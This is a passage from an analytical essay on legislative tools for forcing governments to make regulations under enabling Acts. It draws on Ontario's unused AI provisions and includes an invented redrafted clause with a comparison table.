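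*House Cleaning*, a post on the blog Slaw, counted 45 items on the 2011 list. A reader pointed to rules from the 1980s on working hours, leave and safety for Parliament's own employees as one candidate. The vote to keep provisions has a real effect, since the Senate has repeatedly used it to save a 1998 Act that would carry out the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has itself never come into force.

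Ontario adopted nearly the same rule in 2009, as section 10.1 of its *Legislation Act, 2006*. Kaye records that the attorney general tabled the first list in March 2011. The province publishes the provisions it has repealed under this rule on a page called *Public statute provisions repealed under section 10.1 of the Legislation Act, 2006*.

Section 10.1 covers only provisions that are "not in force". Ontario's government brought the AI sections into force in January 2025, so they can stay on the books without regulations indefinitely and never appear on the list. If the government had not brought them into force, the sections, which received assent in November 2024, would have appeared on the list in early 2034 and been repealed on 31 December 2034, unless the Assembly had voted to keep them.

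As a side effect, the rule lets a government protect an unused power from repeal by bringing it into force, even if it has no plan to use it. There is no sign that Ontario's government had this in mind.

Extending automatic repeal to unused powers in force would be risky, because some powers, such as those for emergencies, are useful even though the government rarely needs them. Extending only the yearly list would be easier and safer. The attorney general would have to name each duty that binds nobody because a regulation is missing, and the responsible minister would have to explain why it is missing.

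Repeal settles the status of an abandoned law, but it never produces rules. A minister who dislikes an Act that has not come into force can wait for it to be repealed.

### Automatic commencement

Australian federal Acts usually let the government choose the starting date, but if it has not done so within six months of assent, the provisions start automatically the next day. An Act can set a longer period. Ontario has used automatic starts in individual Acts, such as its 1999 Act on same-sex couples. It has also used automatic repeal. Kaye gives the example of a 1996 Act creating an agriculture and food institute, which was repealed under its own terms because the government had not started it by 31 March 1999.

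If the age verification duty had started automatically, British ministers would have found it harder to abandon in 2019, because they would have needed Parliament to repeal or postpone it.

But if the duty had begun six months after assent, in October 2017, there would still have been no regulator, no guidance on age checks and no regulations on which sites counted as commercial. Commencement has not been enough in Ontario either, where the AI sections are in force but bind nobody.

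Automatic commencement works better if the regulations have to be ready first. A fixed start date can push a ministry to finish them in time, as it did in South Korea, but only if the ministry would be embarrassed for the law to take effect without them.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause can end a whole statute or only the government's power to make rules under it.

When a power to make rules has an expiry date, a government that wants the rules acts sooner, as in Italy, but one that does not want them can let the power lapse. Wu compares taking the power away to telling people who have put off an unwanted chore that they are no longer allowed to do it. American agencies usually lose money they have not committed by a set date, and this threat works because they want to spend their budgets. They may not mind losing a power to impose unpopular duties.

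Expiry of the whole statute helps people who want rules mainly when the statute contains something the government would hate to lose. Ontario's cyber security powers are a possible example. If they had been due to expire unless the cabinet also made AI regulations, officials would have had a reason to finish both. Expiry of an empty statute hurts only its supporters, who lose even the possibility of rules. If the statute already imposes duties, its supporters have to win a new vote to keep them, and companies can bargain for weaker terms.

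A renewal debate can still be useful, because ministers have to explain what they have done with the law. But a legislature can get that explanation by requiring a report, without putting the law at risk.

### Minimum duties, progress reports and legislative review

The surest way to avoid an empty statute is to include a duty that applies before the agency writes any rules. The 1984 waste law did this for businesses that produced small amounts of hazardous waste. The EPA had until March 1986 to write full standards for them, but from August 1985 the law required most of them to send a standard form with every shipment, so officials could trace the waste before the standards were written.

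Congress also showed that a statute can contain technical detail without making it permanent. It wrote limits for lead, mercury and other substances into the Act and required the EPA to replace them with stricter ones where necessary. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* observes that many provisions are "nearly indistinguishable" from regulations. A mistake in such a provision, however, usually stays until the legislature finds time to correct it. Here the EPA could tighten a limit that was too loose but could not relax one that was too strict.

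Duties to report on progress require little effort, but a government that is late making rules can also be late with the report, as the American personnel office was with its plan for Congress. Britain's age-verification law had a worse flaw, since the reporting period was to begin only when the scheme did. A report meant to expose delay should fall due a fixed time after assent, and it helps only if somebody uses it. The Congressional Research Service points out that members of Congress can write to an agency, call its leaders to a hearing or threaten its funding, and a report gives them the facts to do so.

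Giving legislators a vote on draft regulations can improve a regulation or stop a bad one, but only once there is a draft. In Ontario, a committee of the Assembly checks regulations that the government has already made, including whether they apply retroactively without clear authority, but it has had no AI regulation to check. Review also takes time. Part of the last delay to Britain's age checks was for a second period before Parliament. A legislature that wants both speed and control can approve a default rule when it passes the Act, then review whatever the government proposes in its place.

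### What it costs to force the pace

Gersen and O'Connell point out that deadlines move staff away from work that has none, regardless of which work matters more. A case study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that, under the food-labelling hammer, the FDA neglected other duties, left decisions to more junior staff and had too little time for some scientific questions.

Deadlines may also give the public less say. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies under a deadline more often issued interim final rules, which can take effect before the agency has considered comments. American courts sometimes excuse this when the deadline is tight and the statute is complicated. Less public input would be a loss for AI rules, because hospitals and patients know things about the systems that a ministry does not.

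A bad default can do more harm than a late rule. If a law banned every medical AI system for which the government had set no accuracy standard by a certain day, and the ministry was late, hospitals would have to switch off systems that help doctors spot strokes. The legislature would probably postpone the ban at the last minute, and officials would learn not to take its deadlines seriously. If a default changes almost nothing, however, nobody will press the government to replace it.

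Wu proposes rewarding punctual agencies instead. If an agency met its deadline, courts would review its rule less strictly, or not at all, so it could spend less time preparing for lawsuits. Courts do not seem to do this already. Wu found signs of this in only two of 103 federal appeal decisions. The reward could help a willing but understaffed agency. Wu accepts that it may never suit an agency whose aims conflict with the legislature's, and it would mean less protection against bad rules. It would offer little to Ontario's cabinet, which faces no comparable review for making an AI regulation and none for failing to make one.

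### An illustration: section 5 of Ontario's Act, redrafted

The following invented clause shows how Ontario's legislature could have combined several of these devices when it passed the Act in November 2024.

> (1) From 1 January 2026, every public sector entity that uses an artificial intelligence system to make or recommend decisions about individuals shall publish the system's name, its supplier and the kinds of decision involved.
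>
> (2) The Lieutenant Governor in Council shall make regulations on human oversight, risk management and prohibited uses of those systems by 31 May 2026, and may still make them after that date.
>
> (3) From 1 September 2026 until regulations on human oversight are in force, no public sector entity shall refuse a person a job, benefit or service on the recommendation of such a system unless an employee with authority to decide otherwise has reviewed the case.
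>
> (4) Every six months after royal assent, until the regulations are complete, the Minister shall publish a report containing either draft regulations or the reasons for having none.

The deadline in subsection (2) allows just over 18 months. The cabinet made its first two regulations under the real Act in less than 16 months, and the average American rule takes about 17.

Now suppose that the government had behaved exactly as it did, and made no AI regulations. This would be the position in early December 2026:

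| Who | Under the real Act's AI sections | Under the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A city that uses software to rank applicants for social housing | No duties | Has had to list the software since January, and to have an employee review each refusal since September |
| A ministry that uses AI to assess benefit claims | No duties, but an internal directive applies | The same two legal duties as the city |
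| A hospital whose only AI system writes up medical appointments | No duties | No duties, because the system recommends no decision |
| The cabinet | Free to make regulations or not | Six months late, and still obliged to make them |
| The minister | No reports due | Four progress reports due |

An applicant whom the city turned down in October could look up the software and ask who had reviewed the case. A privacy group could ask a court to order the cabinet to make the regulations, though the court would not write them itself. The group would have a stronger argument than the British unions had in 1995, because the word "shall" and a date leave the cabinet no choice about whether to act.

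The clause has several gaps. It would not cover systems that invent details in medical notes until the cabinet acted. Under section 13 of the Act, the city's refusal would remain valid even if the city skipped the review, so the drafters would need to add an exception there. The cabinet could also end the default with a single vague sentence on human oversight. To prevent that, subsection (3) could stay in force until the regulations gave at least equal protection.

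The default also has drawbacks. A small town would have to find out which of its products contain AI, and some suppliers might not tell it. Employees who review hundreds of refusals may start to approve the software's answers without much thought. If the reviews proved expensive, cities and hospitals would press the ministry for rules better suited to their work, as a hammer is meant to make them do. If the reviews proved easy, the default might remain for years, but the housing applicant would still have some protection.

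The government that introduced the real Act had a majority, so it would have had to agree to limit itself. It might have had one selfish reason to do so, because Ontario's open-ended powers will pass to whichever party governs next. MacDonald and McGrath argue that American majorities set deadlines for a similar reason. They expect to lose power eventually and want the rules finished before their opponents can shape them.
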